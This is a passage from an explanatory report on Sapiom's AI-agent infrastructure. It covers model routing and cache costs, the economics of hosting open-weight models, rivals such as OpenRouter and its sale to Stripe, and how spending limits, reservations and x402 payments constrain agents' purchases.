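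The router did this while switching models relatively rarely. In successful ScienceWorld runs, it switched about five times, compared with about 20 for an earlier router, Router-R1. After an error, it kept the same model 90% of the time, compared with 38% for Router-R1, and its next step was more likely to succeed. On the exam questions, it learned to favour DeepSeek for searching, GPT-5 for writing code and Kimi K2 for reading web pages.

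In the same tests, OpenRouter's automatic router scored −26.4 on ScienceWorld because it underestimated the difficulty of the tasks and relied on small models. On the exam, it cost more than twice as much as GPT-5 and got fewer answers right. It again had a different set of models to choose from, so Zhang and colleagues could not tell how much of its performance was due to its choices and how much to the models available.

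*AgentRouter* reports a larger saving, 71.8%, with 97.3% of the frontier model's quality, but its runs were only 4 to 12 steps long and its classifier chose among older models. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026) argues that choosing a model call by call cannot work well for agents with several roles, such as a planner and a solver, because the best model for one role depends on which models fill the others. It instead tests combinations of models across all the roles.

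Weaker models often need extra steps, which also makes the choice harder. In *FormulaCode* (2026), agents tried to make large programs run faster. The more expensive models gave the best results for the money, and weaker ones often used more tokens.

A cheaper model that uses more tokens still saves money if its price per token is low enough. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2 used about twice as many tokens per run as Claude Opus 4.6 but cost 7 cents instead of 63, because its average price per token was roughly a nineteenth of Opus's. DeepSeek solved only 42% of tasks in all three attempts, compared with 71% for Opus. Even so, DeepSeek cost 50 cents for each task it solved all three times, while Opus cost $2.67. At that price gap, a business that can detect failures cheaply may still prefer the weaker model.

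### What it costs to switch models

Changing models partway through a run also loses the discount from prompt caching, because one model cannot use another's cache. At step 40 of the 50-step run described earlier, the context is 88,000 tokens, and 86,000 of them were sent in earlier calls. Suppose the agent's current model charges $5 per million input tokens, $0.50 per million to read cached tokens and $6.25 per million to cache new ones. Reading the old text costs 4.3 cents and caching the new text costs 1.25 cents, for a total of about 5.6 cents. A model that charges $1 per million input tokens but has nothing cached from the run must process all 88,000 tokens at full price, which costs 8.8 cents.

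So the same input costs nearly 60% more on a model with a list price 80% lower. That model could still be cheaper overall if the step needs a long answer. With output priced at five times input on both models, the $1 model costs less for that call if each would write more than about 1,600 tokens.

According to *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026), handing a single step to another model saves money on input only if that model's ordinary input price is below the first model's price for cached reads. In the example, the cheap model would have to charge less than about 50 cents per million input tokens, or less than 20 cents if the agent were running on Claude Fable 5.2.

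An agent that switches permanently pays for the new model's cache only once. If it moves to the $1 model at step 40 and stays there for the last 11 calls, the input for those calls costs $0.23, compared with $0.67 on the $5 model. By the third call, the agent has spent less than it would have without switching. These figures assume that the cheap model gives the same proportional discounts and needs no extra steps.

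Many routing studies leave these costs out. Kumar and Pandey recalculated the cost of 600 recorded coding runs, most of them dozens of steps long, and found that ignoring the cache made the runs look 7.1 times as expensive as they were. Their simulation assumed nearly perfect caching. With a cache that worked only 75% as well, the runs looked 2.4 times as expensive. They list *AgentRouter*, *SWE-Router* and *MTRouter* among the studies that do not account for cache pricing, so the savings those papers report may be smaller in practice.

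A router can include the cache in its estimates. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MultiTurnRoute*, calculate the cost of a call as:

cost = (input price × input tokens) − (cache discount × cached tokens) + (output price × output tokens)

The cache discount is the difference between a model's ordinary input price and its cached price. The router keeps a separate count of cached tokens for each model. In tests on chat conversations, estimates that ignored the cache were off by about 95% on average by the sixth turn. Xue and colleagues' router matched the strongest model's quality for up to 20.3% less than the next-best router.

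Switching models often can save money. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues replayed multi-turn conversations with caching included and found that staying with one model until it seemed likely to fail cost 7.3% more than choosing afresh at every turn, with similar accuracy. But most requests in their data were short, so there was usually little cached text to lose by switching. An agent with 88,000 tokens of context has far more cached text to lose.

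Developers can also use a cheap model without sending it the whole context. In *Delegent* (2026), a frontier model gives a small model parts of a programming task, with a short written brief. The small model reads only what it needs, and the frontier model keeps its cache. This cut the cost of tasks by 66% with GPT-6.1 Sol and by 31% with Claude Opus 5.5. Sol normally took 84 turns per task and could delegate much of its editing and testing. Opus planned more and took only 18 turns, so it had less to delegate. The developer has to build this into the agent, because a router that only picks a model for each call cannot divide the work.

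### What Sapiom discloses about Router

Sapiom publicly explains how to connect to Router and what Router records, but says little about how it chooses a model. Once a customer has changed the address and key, Router makes the choice, and the sample request on Sapiom's product page does not name a model. This was new in August. In June, Sapiom's developer guide, *AI Model Access*, still required developers to name a model in every request, which Sapiom then passed to OpenRouter.

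According to the product page, Router weighs the needs of the task against cost, quality, speed, reliability, availability and company policy. A diagram adds the size of the input and the context to these factors. It also shows that a request can go to one of three tiers of model, be retried, fall back to another route, or be put on a "policy hold", presumably if it breaks a company's rules.

Sapiom does not explain on the page what triggers a fallback. Among routing services, "fallback" commonly means switching to another supplier when the first is down or returns an error. A cascade also switches when the answer is poor, which requires a way to check the answer, and Sapiom does not mention one.

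Router logs the cost and route of every call. Sapiom also says each execution has a record of every step's cost, duration, outcome and number of retries. These records would show a customer which calls went to cheap models and which steps kept failing. Sapiom does not define "outcome", and the records are less useful for judging quality if it means only that the step finished, not that the answer was right.

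The product page and launch post do not say whether Router uses fixed rules, a classifier, a cascade or some combination. They also do not explain how it estimates quality, what data it learned from or whether customers can set the threshold. Neither includes an accuracy test, such as a comparison between Router and a single frontier model on the same tasks.

The documentation also doesn't explain how Router handles the cache. If Router doesn't account for what each model has stored, sending one step of a long run to a model with a lower list price could raise the cost of the run. Router may well avoid this by keeping a run on one model or by counting cached tokens.

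A customer can test much of this by randomly assigning half of its new tasks to Router and half to its usual model, then scoring the finished work the same way. Comparing whole tasks would capture extra steps, lost caching and errors that carry forward, which replaying single calls would miss.

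## How Sapiom and its rivals supply and price the models

Most routing companies buy every model call from other suppliers, but Sapiom runs some models itself. Albergotti reports that it serves open-weight models from its own server racks in a San Jose data centre. Sapiom charges customers for the computing power they use, without the premium a middleman would add to the price of a model.

Sapiom sets the price of its own computing power, and that price can include a profit. Router also sends hard tasks to frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the parameters of theirs, so Sapiom cannot host them and has to buy those calls from the developers or from a reseller. It has not published what it charges for those calls.

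### What Sapiom discloses about its models and prices

Sapiom does not publish a list of the models it hosts. In its August developer guide, it tells developers not to rely on a fixed number of models or a copied list of providers, and refers them to a catalogue for signed-in customers, which also contains prices and usage limits. It advises them to let Sapiom choose the model unless they have a specific need. A sample result in the guide has fields for the model used, the cost in dollars and the number of input, output and cached tokens, so a customer could work out afterwards roughly what it had paid per token.

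Sapiom's public price list shows AI models as priced "per token" but gives no rate. It does give prices for other services, such as 0.6 cents for a web search and 1.5 cents for a phone verification code. Each Runtime run also includes some use of "Sapiom-hosted intelligence", with a larger allowance on the $200 monthly plan, but Sapiom doesn't give the amount for either plan. Large customers can commit to an amount of inference in advance and negotiate the price.

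Sapiom appears to have started hosting models only recently. In its April documentation, it named OpenRouter as its supplier of models and sent developers to OpenRouter's website for prices, and it still did so in June. The 400 models it advertised in those months were OpenRouter's catalogue. By August, Sapiom was competing with OpenRouter and wrote in its press release, "We operate our own inference capacity." It did not say where it now gets frontier models. If it still buys them through OpenRouter, it depends on its best-known rival for the calls it cannot serve itself.

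Sapiom also said in the release that it was hiring for post-training, the additional training that adapts a finished model to particular work. So it may plan to modify open-weight models for its customers' agents, which a pure middleman could not easily do.

### The cost of running an open-weight model

A server costs about the same per hour whether it is busy or idle, so the cost of each token depends on how much of the server's capacity the owner uses. Utilisation is the number of tokens a server produces divided by the number it could produce at full load:

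cost per million tokens = hourly server cost ÷ (millions of tokens per hour at full load × utilisation)

Suppose a server costs $20 an hour and produces 10,000 tokens a second at full load, or 36 million an hour. A million tokens then cost $0.56. At 20% utilisation, the server produces 7.2 million tokens an hour, and a million tokens cost $2.78.

The hourly cost is realistic. *Inference Pricing*, from the cloud company DigitalOcean, lists a server with eight AMD MI300X chips at $20.70 an hour (last verified on 1 December 2026). A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips costs $83.10 an hour, so it would have to produce about four times as many tokens to match the first server's cost per token. A company that buys its servers pays up front, but it still has to spread the cost over the tokens it sells.

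The speed is harder to determine, because large models run more slowly than small ones and a server reaches its top speed only when it answers many requests at once.

Sapiom's alternative is to buy the same tokens from another host, a company that runs open-weight models and sells access to them. Running its own server is cheaper only above a certain utilisation:

break-even utilisation = cost per million tokens at full load ÷ market price per million tokens

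The table applies this to current prices from DigitalOcean and two other hosts, taken from Doubleword's *Models & Pricing* and CloudSigma's public price list. It assumes a $20 server that produces 10,000 tokens a second with the small "Flash" models and 2,000 with the larger ones.

| Model | Host | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Break-even utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
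| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DigitalOcean | $0.30 | $1.20 | 46% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Doubleword | $0.15 | $0.60 | 93% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | DigitalOcean, Doubleword | $0.15 | $0.50 | Over 100% |
| GLM-5.3 | DigitalOcean | $1.40 | $4.40 | 63% |
| GLM-5.3 | CloudSigma | $0.56 | $2.50 | Over 100% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | All three | $2.00 | $10.00 | 28% |

Where the figure is over 100%, the assumed server would lose money even when full, though a host with faster servers or cheaper electricity could still make a profit at those prices. The results also depend heavily on which competitor sets the market price. A server running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash can break even while idle more than half the time at DigitalOcean's price, but it has to be busy almost constantly at Doubleword's.

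These figures use only the output price, although most of the tokens agents use are input. Hosts also earn money on input, but processing it leaves the server less capacity for output. If hosts price each kind of token in proportion to the work it requires, these effects cancel out and the break-even point stays the same.

High utilisation is hard to sustain because customers do not spread their requests evenly over time. An owner that wants to serve everyone immediately needs enough servers for the busiest hour. If that hour brings three times the average traffic, average utilisation cannot exceed 33%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would then cost at least $1.67 per million output tokens on the assumed server, more than either host charges.

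One remedy is a discount for customers who can wait. Doubleword charges $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro in real time, and $5 if the customer accepts a wait of up to 24 hours. Many agents could use such a discount, since they run on a schedule with nobody waiting. Sapiom could move some of its scheduled Runtime work to quiet hours, though it has not said it does.

Sapiom may not need many servers. If each of 100,000 daily runs produced 25,000 tokens, as in the 50-step example, generating that output would keep about three of the assumed servers busy around the clock. Processing the input would raise that to about eight, if DigitalOcean's prices for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reflect the work involved. Losing one large customer could leave much of such a small fleet idle.

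Owning servers does not help a company supply cheap closed models, which now compete directly with open-weight ones. DigitalOcean lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which any middleman can supply, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 costs the same for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. At DigitalOcean's prices, the 50-step run would cost about 8 cents on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 5.4 cents on Luna, compared with $2.65 on Claude Fable 5.2. This assumes all three models take the same steps and write the same amount.

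The consultancy ML6 argues that running open-weight models in-house is cheaper than buying access to them only for specific, high-volume workloads. It says the main benefits are control over data, easier auditing and less dependence on suppliers. Sapiom is in a better position than a single company with its own servers because it can pool the traffic of a few thousand customers whose busy hours may differ, but every other host can do the same.

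Hosting also gives Sapiom a financial interest in Router's choices. A call to one of its own servers with spare capacity costs Sapiom little more than electricity, while a call to a frontier model costs whatever the supplier charges. Depending on how it prices the two, Sapiom could earn more by sending borderline calls to its own servers, even if a frontier model would handle them slightly better. Customers can guard against this by scoring finished work themselves.

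### How close open-weight models are to the frontier

The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the best closed ones. People who sell AI infrastructure disagree about how much that matters. Tenry Fu, chief executive of Spectro Cloud, says in Sacra's *Open-weight Models Enable On-Prem AI* that the gap is one or two months at most. His company sells software for running AI on a customer's own hardware, so he benefits if businesses think open-weight models are good enough.

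Augusto Marietti, chief executive of the software company Kong, disagrees. He told Asplund in *Augusto Marietti, CEO of Kong, on the end of tokenmaxxing* that open models were "not even close" to parity. He based this on a year of anonymised traffic from Kong's customers, in which Anthropic was clearly ahead. Traffic measures what companies use rather than what the models can do. Fu and Marietti could both be right, since a business may pay extra for a model that is only two months ahead if the work is important enough.

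On OpenRouter, by contrast, the five most popular models in August were all open, according to Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026). OpenAI and Google had one model each in the top ten, and Anthropic had none. OpenRouter attracts developers looking for low prices, while a company that wants only Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic. Kong's customers are mostly large enterprises, so neither group represents the whole market.

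Prices suggest that customers still see a difference in quality. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as the mid-priced closed models Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra cost four times as much. If customers thought Kimi was as good as Fable, fewer of them would pay Fable's price, although habit and company policy also influence what they buy.

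Direct measurements of models quickly go out of date. Claude Opus 4.6 was well ahead of DeepSeek V3.2 in *Claw-Eval*, but both developers have since released better models, so the gap may have changed.

Sapiom's business depends less on how good the best open-weight model is than on how many calls need a better one. Zerbib told Albergotti that "in 95% of cases" an expensive frontier model makes no sense. He cited no test to support the figure, and the share will vary between customers.

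### OpenRouter's marketplace and the Stripe deal

OpenRouter is a marketplace that offers more than 400 models from over 80 providers through one connection. Its customers include Nvidia, Zoom and the app-building company Lovable. Marietti calls it the Costco of AI models and says its fee is about 5% of what customers spend.

Asplund, of the research firm Sacra, put OpenRouter's annualised revenue at $10 million in July 2025 and $50 million in June 2026. If all of the $50 million came from a 5% fee, customers were spending about $1 billion a year on models through OpenRouter. Albergotti reports traffic of 25 trillion tokens a week, or 1.3 quadrillion a year. Customers would then pay an average of 77 cents per million tokens, of which OpenRouter would keep about 4 cents. This is only a rough estimate because the revenue and traffic figures come from different months, but it fits a marketplace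 where cheap models and cached text make up most of the use.

OpenRouter's percentage fee creates a different conflict of interest from Sapiom's. It earns more when customers choose expensive models, so it loses revenue when its router selects a cheaper one. It may still gain overall if low prices attract more customers.

When Goldman wrote about routers in early August, OpenRouter was reportedly in talks to sell itself to the payments company Stripe for up to $10 billion. Stripe has since announced an agreement to buy OpenRouter, but the companies did not disclose the price. SiliconANGLE's *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, cites three reported prices: more than $7 billion from Bloomberg, $7.5 billion from the *New York Times* and more than $8 billion, mostly in stock, from Axios. According to the article, the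 deal should close within weeks.

Investors had valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion a few months before Stripe agreed to buy it for $8 billion, according to Semafor's *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion* (2026). That price is 160 times OpenRouter's annualised revenue in June. Constellation Research's *Stripe buys OpenRouter* reports that OpenRouter said it would continue to run independently and route in the user's interest.

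### Gateways, cloud bundles and free routers

Large companies often want to keep routing inside their own networks. Kong sells them a gateway, software that sits between employees or agents and the models they use. It can send simple prompts to cheap models, shorten prompts, and reuse stored answers to common questions. It can also remove sensitive information, such as medical records, before a prompt reaches a model. Marietti says the gateway's enterprise customers rose from about 10 to about 100 in a year. He distinguishes this business from OpenRouter and the public gateways of Cloudflare and Vercel, which offer many models through one API key and take a cut.

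Some cloud companies include routing with the models they already sell, as Amazon does in Bedrock and Microsoft does in Azure. DigitalOcean comes closer to Sapiom's offer. It hosts open-weight models, sells Anthropic's and OpenAI's models at those companies' published rates, and charges nothing for its router during public preview. It also publishes its token prices.

Other hosts are moving in the same direction. Spectro Cloud's *Model routers are having a moment, but they're only half a solution* (2026) reports that Fireworks, which sells access to open-weight models, has launched Nexus, a router that sends routine coding work to those models. The start-up Sail sells inference specifically for long-running agents, such as code reviewers that work for three or four hours at a time. It launched the service in March and was processing trillions of tokens a week by June, according to Fortune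 (2026).

Companies with enough engineers can run free open-source routers such as LiteLLM on their own machines. They pay for the models and for the staff who maintain the system. Marietti, who sells a competing product, says LiteLLM is relatively slow and tends to break under heavy load.

TrustedRouter publishes all its code and runs the router as a service. It offers more than 600 models. The company cannot read customers' prompts because it uses confidential computing, which isolates data while a server processes it. Axios' *AI startup TrustedRouter raises $1.25 million* reports that the company had recently handled more than a billion tokens in a day. OpenRouter's traffic would be about 3,600 times that.

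Ramp, which makes software for managing business expenses, built a router for its own use and then opened it to the public. Its suppliers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Fireworks, and it says all its models run in the United States. Until 31 December 2026, Ramp is offering free routing and $26 in credits towards the cost of models. Ramp does not give a price for 2027 with the offer.

### Whether routing is already a commodity

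Albergotti raises the main objection to Sapiom's business, which is that routing may already be a commodity, a product so similar across sellers that buyers choose mostly on price. He cites a market tracker that counts 80 active competitors. Goldman says Salesforce, Databricks and the video company Runway also have routers, and that Cursor and Meta are reportedly building their own.

Technical quality may not set these products apart for long. In the tests described earlier, elaborate routers did little better than one that grouped similar questions, so a newcomer may be able to catch up quickly. Customers can also switch from Sapiom's Router to any rival that uses the same format by changing two lines of code.

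Stripe's purchase of OpenRouter could push prices down further. Semafor argues that Stripe can let routing become a low-margin business because it can make money from related services, such as billing, tax and fraud prevention. The high price of the deal is therefore weak evidence that routing will be profitable by itself. Stripe may be paying mainly for OpenRouter's customers and data on their spending. Sapiom has raised $50 million in total and could not match a long period of subsidised prices.

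Sapiom is betting on owning the inference and the controls around it, according to The Next Web. Its servers could give it an advantage if it keeps them busy and runs them more efficiently than other hosts. But Doubleword already sells DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at close to what it would cost to run on the assumed server at full load, so Sapiom has little room to charge less. Sapiom's advantage over middlemen is also small. Avoiding a middleman's 5% fee saves far less than choosing a model that costs a tenth as much, and middlemen can offer that choice too.

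The other services Sapiom sells to agents are a more promising source of profit. If an additional Runtime run used 8 cents' worth of tokens, as in the DeepSeek example, Sapiom could supply them at cost and still have most of its 50-cent or $1 fee left for hosting, retries and profit. The runs included in the $200 plan leave less, since Sapiom receives only 10 cents for each.

These services could also make customers less likely to leave. A business whose agents store their memory in Runtime, search the web through Sapiom and follow its spending rules would have to replace all of that if it switched providers. But Zerbib says most teams start with Router alone, so Sapiom still has to persuade them to pay for hosting they could arrange elsewhere.

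Chris Clark of OpenRouter argues that routing is much harder to run than it looks. He told Goldman that a reliable service has to monitor thousands of connections to models, respond quickly to outages and changes in specifications, and keep checking suppliers' data policies and hardware settings. "It's not a thin software wrapper," he said. Clark has an interest in discouraging competitors, but customers would quickly notice failures in any of these areas.

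A router's reliability matters more as companies try to avoid depending on one developer. Florian Douetteau, chief executive of the AI software company Dataiku, told Goldman that recent restrictions on access to Anthropic's Fable model had made customers reconsider relying on a single provider. A router lets them switch providers, but only while the router is working.

If Clark is right, companies with the most operating experience have the advantage. OpenRouter launched in 2023, and Sapiom's Router launched in August 2026. Sapiom runs its own servers, so it can control the settings of its open-weight models, but it is also responsible for repairs and spare capacity. If the San Jose site failed, Sapiom would need another site or an outside host to keep those models available.

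## How spending limits are enforced before an agent acts

A router makes each model call cheaper, but it does not stop an agent from making too many calls or buying the wrong things. To prevent that, Sapiom checks each purchase against rules the customer has set. In Sapiom's example, a research agent needs an article behind an $8 paywall. Companies usually either make the agent wait for a person or give it a card or account key that would let it spend far more than $8.

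Before a task begins, a team using Sapiom sets what the agent may use, how much it may spend and which purchases need a person's approval. When the agent reaches a paywalled article, Sapiom checks which agent is making the request, what it is trying to buy and whether the price is within the limits. If all three checks pass, the agent gets the article and Sapiom attaches the authorisation to the receipt. Otherwise the purchase does not go through. Model calls, computing power and paid tools go through the same process, which takes milliseconds according to Sapiom's *Governance*.

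An agent whose purchase is refused receives an error identifying the limit it would have exceeded. The developer has to decide what the agent does next, such as looking for a free copy of the article or asking a person. An agent without instructions for this may fail partway through its task.

The check also depends on knowing which agent is making the request. In Sapiom's sample code for model calls, the developer's software sends an account key and a name for the agent. If Sapiom relied on those alone, a faulty or hijacked agent could spend another agent's budget by using its name. Zerbib told Okta that the two companies were exploring how Okta's identity technology could authenticate agents, but he did not announce a product.

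### Setting the rules

Sapiom's *Setting Up Rules* lists spending limits per run, day, week and month. Customers can also limit the number of requests or tokens, and apply a rule to one service, one agent or a group of agents.

The example in Sapiom's *Create a new rule* limits an agent to $10 in any 24 hours. Because the 24-hour period is rolling, the agent cannot spend $10 just before midnight and another $10 just after. The limit appears to apply to each agent separately. If the customer with 34,000 agents gave each of them this limit, together they could spend $340,000 a day, so the customer would need a second limit on the total. Sapiom also recommends combining per-run, daily and monthly limits.

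The controls depend on the customer's plan. Nevermined reports that the free plan has rules for the whole account, the $200 plan adds rules for individual agents, and only the custom plan includes organisation-wide policies.

### Why a dashboard is too late

A dashboard reports spending after it has happened, so someone has to notice a problem and stop it. Suppose a fault makes the research agent buy the same $8 article every ten seconds, starting at 9 p.m. By 9 a.m. it has made 4,320 purchases and spent $34,560. A daily limit of $40 would have stopped it after five purchases.

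Alerts shorten the delay only if somebody is there to act on them. Sapiom suggests setting one at 80% of each limit, so that the team can raise the limit before it interrupts useful work. A dashboard also helps a team choose its limits by showing what its agents normally spend.

### Reserving the maximum cost

Unlike the article, a model call has no fixed price. Polygon's *Per-inference billing for AI APIs* explains that a short response may cost cents and a long one dollars, and that the seller doesn't know the price until the model has finished.

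The usual remedy is to reserve the most the call could cost, then charge the actual cost and release the rest. Hotels do something similar when they hold a deposit on a guest's card. The developer sets a limit on the length of the reply, which gives:

maximum cost = input tokens × highest input price + output limit × output price

In an example from Base, a blockchain network, the buyer authorises up to 10 cents and the seller charges the 4 cents the work costs. Sellers also have to decide in advance what they will charge if a call fails or stops halfway.

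The maximum cost of an agent's call can be far above its actual cost. At step 40 of the 50-step run described earlier, the agent sends 88,000 tokens to Claude Fable 5.2. If the cache works and the model writes 500 tokens, the call costs about 6 cents. If the cache has expired, storing the whole context again would cost 88 cents. A reply of 4,096 tokens, the default limit in Sapiom's June guide, would add 16 cents. To cover both, the system would have to reserve $1.04, about 18 times the likely cost.

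If 100 agents reached this step together, a $100 budget could allow only 95 of their calls, although all 100 would probably cost less than $6 in total. APIYI, which resells access to AI models, warns customers that its system can refuse a call for lack of funds even when the balance would have covered the actual charge. A lower output limit reduces the problem but may cut off an answer the agent needs.

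Another option is to reserve money for the whole run. Schematic's *Credit Holds* describes a document-processing job that reserves 900 credits, uses 220, 410 and 95 in its three steps, and gets 175 back. The job can then run out of credit halfway only if the estimate was too low, which is a real risk with agents because their costs vary widely even when they repeat the same task.

### When agents share a budget

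Reserving money also prevents agents from spending the same dollars twice. Suppose 20 research agents share a daily budget of $100, have already spent $90, and all try to buy an $8 article at the same moment. Without reservations, the system checks each request separately against the recorded $90 and approves all 20, because each purchase alone would bring the total to only $98. The agents spend another $160, which brings the actual total to $250.

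The overspend grows with the number of simultaneous requests. If N agents each want to spend p and there is just enough left in the budget for one purchase, the group can exceed the budget by:

(N − 1) × p

To prevent this, the system must check the balance and reserve the money in a single step that no other request can interrupt. The first agent's reservation then raises the total to $98. The second request would raise it to $106, so the system refuses it and the 18 after it. *Authorize*, from the billing company Chargebee's documentation, describes this kind of reservation, which sets credits aside immediately so that simultaneous operations cannot spend them again.

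According to Sapiom's June guide, a customer authorises a maximum cost for each model call, based on the output limit, and pays for the tokens the model actually produces. Developers can also request a price estimate without running the call. Sapiom does not explain whether the authorised maximum counts against a shared budget during the call, or whether the system checks the budget and reserves the amount in one step.

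A spending limit based on estimated costs can fail if the estimates are too low. The sample data in Sapiom's *Create a new transaction* includes an estimated cost of 5 cents that is later replaced with an actual cost of 25 cents. These figures are placeholders, but they show that the system allows the final cost to exceed the estimate. If the budget counted only the estimates, 1,000 such calls running at once would appear to cost $50 but actually cost $250.

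In Computer Weekly's *Sapiom CEO*, Zerbib said the platform handles simultaneous activity with rate limits, quotas and backpressure, which slows requests down when too many arrive. These reduce the number of agents that can spend at once, but they do not guarantee that agents stay within a shared budget. A customer could test this by giving a group of agents a small shared limit and having them all make purchases at the same time.

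### Paying one cent

Cards work better for an $8 article than for a one-cent text message, because card processors usually charge a fixed fee on each payment, which can be many times the price of the message. Building a checkout for such a small purchase, or asking someone to approve it, is also hardly worth the effort. Teams therefore tend to give their agents a shared account with a spending limit.

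Sapiom uses x402, an open payment standard from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Its name comes from 402, the code a web server sends to indicate that payment is required. Coinbase's *How x402 works* describes the exchange, which has four main stages:

1. The agent requests something, such as an article.
2. The server replies with the price, the recipient and the kinds of payment it accepts.
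3. The agent signs a payment and sends the request again with the payment attached.
4. The server confirms that the payment is valid, does the work, collects the money and delivers the result.

Most servers use a specialised service called a facilitator to check and collect payments. Buyers usually pay in a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. They need a funded digital wallet but no account with the seller. Sellers can charge a fixed price, charge the actual cost up to an agreed maximum, or collect many small payments in one batch.

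In the second stage, Sapiom can check the real price. Under Sapiom's *Reauthorize a transaction with x402 payment data*, the developer's software forwards the seller's terms to Sapiom, which must authorise the transaction again before the agent pays. Sapiom's software kit handles this exchange, so developers do not have to program it themselves.

Sapiom can also settle its own payments by book transfer, which moves money between accounts on the same ledger. This suits a one-cent message bought through Sapiom, since no bank or blockchain has to process each payment.

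### What Fewsats added

Many sellers do not accept x402. When Sapiom bought Fewsats in June 2026, it gained software for making payments by bank transfer, card or stablecoin through a single connection, so an agent can request a purchase without the developer building a connection for each method. Fewsats could handle payments of less than a cent and left settlement to licensed payment processors.

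Sapiom also gained Fewsats' founder, Jordi Montes, who now leads its payments work. Montes previously worked at Lightning Labs on what became L402, another standard that lets software pay for web services without an account. Zerbib wrote that he had been looking for builders rather than an acquisition, so hiring Montes may have mattered as much as the software. Zerbib did not give a price or explain which parts of Fewsats would go into Sapiom's products.

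### Sapiom and Mastercard

The day before Sapiom announced the purchase, Mastercard (2026) launched Agent Pay for Machines, a programme for small, frequent payments between agents. Its features partly overlap with Sapiom's. The Block's *Mastercard unveils Agent Pay for Machines to support autonomous AI transactions* reports that users can set spending limits that the system enforces automatically. According to Fortune (2026), Mastercard records the permissions people give their agents on blockchains, where others involved in a purchase can verify them. Sapiom's receipts are mainly useful to its own customer, while a seller could use Mastercard's records to check that an agent has permission to buy.

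Sapiom is one of the programme's initial participants, but its role seems small or at least undefined. It was not among the 12 companies Mastercard named at the top of its press release. It appears in the longer list of "initial participants and supporters" published by TechIntelPro, alongside Stripe and Nevermined, and The Paypers, a payments news site, places it among the "broader participants". Neither outlet reports what Sapiom contributes or whether its customers can use the system. Zerbib's August post discusses payments at length but doesn't mention Mastercard.

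### The record of each run

Sapiom records what an agent did as well as what it bought. According to Sapiom's *Inspect a run*, a customer can open a run to see its steps in order, with the input, output or error, duration and number of attempts for each. If one agent started another, the record links the two runs. A team can use this to find a step that failed four times before it worked.

Sapiom has given conflicting accounts of its cost data. In its August post, the company said the run record showed each step's cost, but *Inspect a run* states that the system gives one charge for the whole run and does not divide it between steps. Sapiom also stores the cost of individual transactions with the agent's identity, so a customer may be able to work out the cost of some steps.

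The record also doesn't add the cost of a run to the cost of the runs it started. OpenAI advises developers to include the work of such subagents when they estimate what an agent costs. To do that, a Sapiom customer would have to follow the links between runs and add up the charges.

A business can add up those charges to find what it spent, but it also needs to know how many tasks the agent did correctly to calculate its cost per completed task. In Sapiom's *Complete a transaction*, the sample outcome is "success", but a payment can succeed even if the agent bought the wrong article. Suppose 1,000 refund runs cost $600 and 980 finish without an error, which works out to 61 cents per finished run. If the store's staff find that only 800 of the refunds were correct, the cost per completed task is 75 cents, not including the time they spent checking.

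### What the checks cannot prevent

A budget limits how much a run can lose, but it doesn't ensure that the money is well spent. The 50-step run costs $2.65 with caching. A limit of $2 per run would stop it after 39 steps, with the money spent and the task unfinished. If each call had to reserve its maximum cost, the run would stop after 25 steps, having spent $1.24. Either way, the store would have saved money by setting a higher limit or never starting the run.

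Zerbib told Computer Weekly that budgets, permissions and goals prevent agents from buying things without producing value. That claim is too strong, because limits can stop endless spending but an agent can still waste its entire budget every day without breaking a rule. Zerbib more convincingly suggested tracing spending to particular agents and judging whether it was useful, which requires someone to evaluate the work.

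A permitted purchase can still be a mistake, because the rules can establish that the article costs $8 and the agent may spend $10, but not that it is the right article. Some of the information Sapiom checks may also come from the agent. Under Sapiom's newer instructions for card purchases, merchants that support a shared checkout standard send it the items and total directly. For other merchants, Sapiom relies on what the agent read from the checkout page, so it checks the wrong total if the agent misreads it.

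Card purchases have an additional safeguard. The buyer approves the purchase on a page hosted by Sapiom, and the agent receives only a placeholder for the card number. Someone paying for the $8 article by card may therefore still have to stop and approve it, unlike the buyer in Sapiom's August example.

Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a similar system, in which a person reviews every request. Human review catches more mistakes but is too expensive for small payments. If the reviewer earns $30 an hour and takes one minute, each approval costs 50 cents, which adds 6% to the cost of the article and raises the cost of a one-cent text message to 51 cents.

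Mistaken payments are hard to reverse with x402. Avalanche, another blockchain network, lists the absence of chargebacks as an advantage because sellers know a payment is final. The buyer has to ask the seller for a refund.

Retries can also cause duplicate payments. If the connection drops after the agent pays but before the article arrives, the agent may try again and pay another $8. A payment system can prevent this by recognising the repeated request. API Evangelist's *Sapiom*, a profile from July 2026, gave the company zero points out of nine for this feature. The score depends on published technical documents, so Sapiom may have protection it has not documented.

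The checks cover only purchases made through Sapiom. An agent that also has the customer's card number, or a key for another service, can spend outside the limits. A customer that wants firm control has to remove those other ways to pay, which makes its agents more dependent on Sapiom.

If every call passes through one service, a failure there can stop every agent at once. Even a service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month. At 100,000 runs a day, roughly 3,000 runs would start during those minutes. Sapiom's documentation on spending rules does not specify whether purchases are blocked or allowed when its checks are unavailable. Blocking them would protect the budget but stop the work, while allowing them would keep agents working without spending limits.

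Customers can prepare by keeping an account with a model provider and switching their agents to it during an outage. Sapiom's limits would not apply to that account, so customers would need a separate cap on it.

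## How large the savings are

Sapiom's main evidence that it saves customers money is the case of Polsia, a San Francisco company whose AI agents build and run small businesses. A customer describes an idea, and the agents work on it every night, such as by writing code for the website, fixing a bug or placing advertisements. Polsia emails the customer a report in the morning. *The one-person unicorn* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported that Polsia's founder, Ben Broca (also known as Ben Cera), was its only employee.

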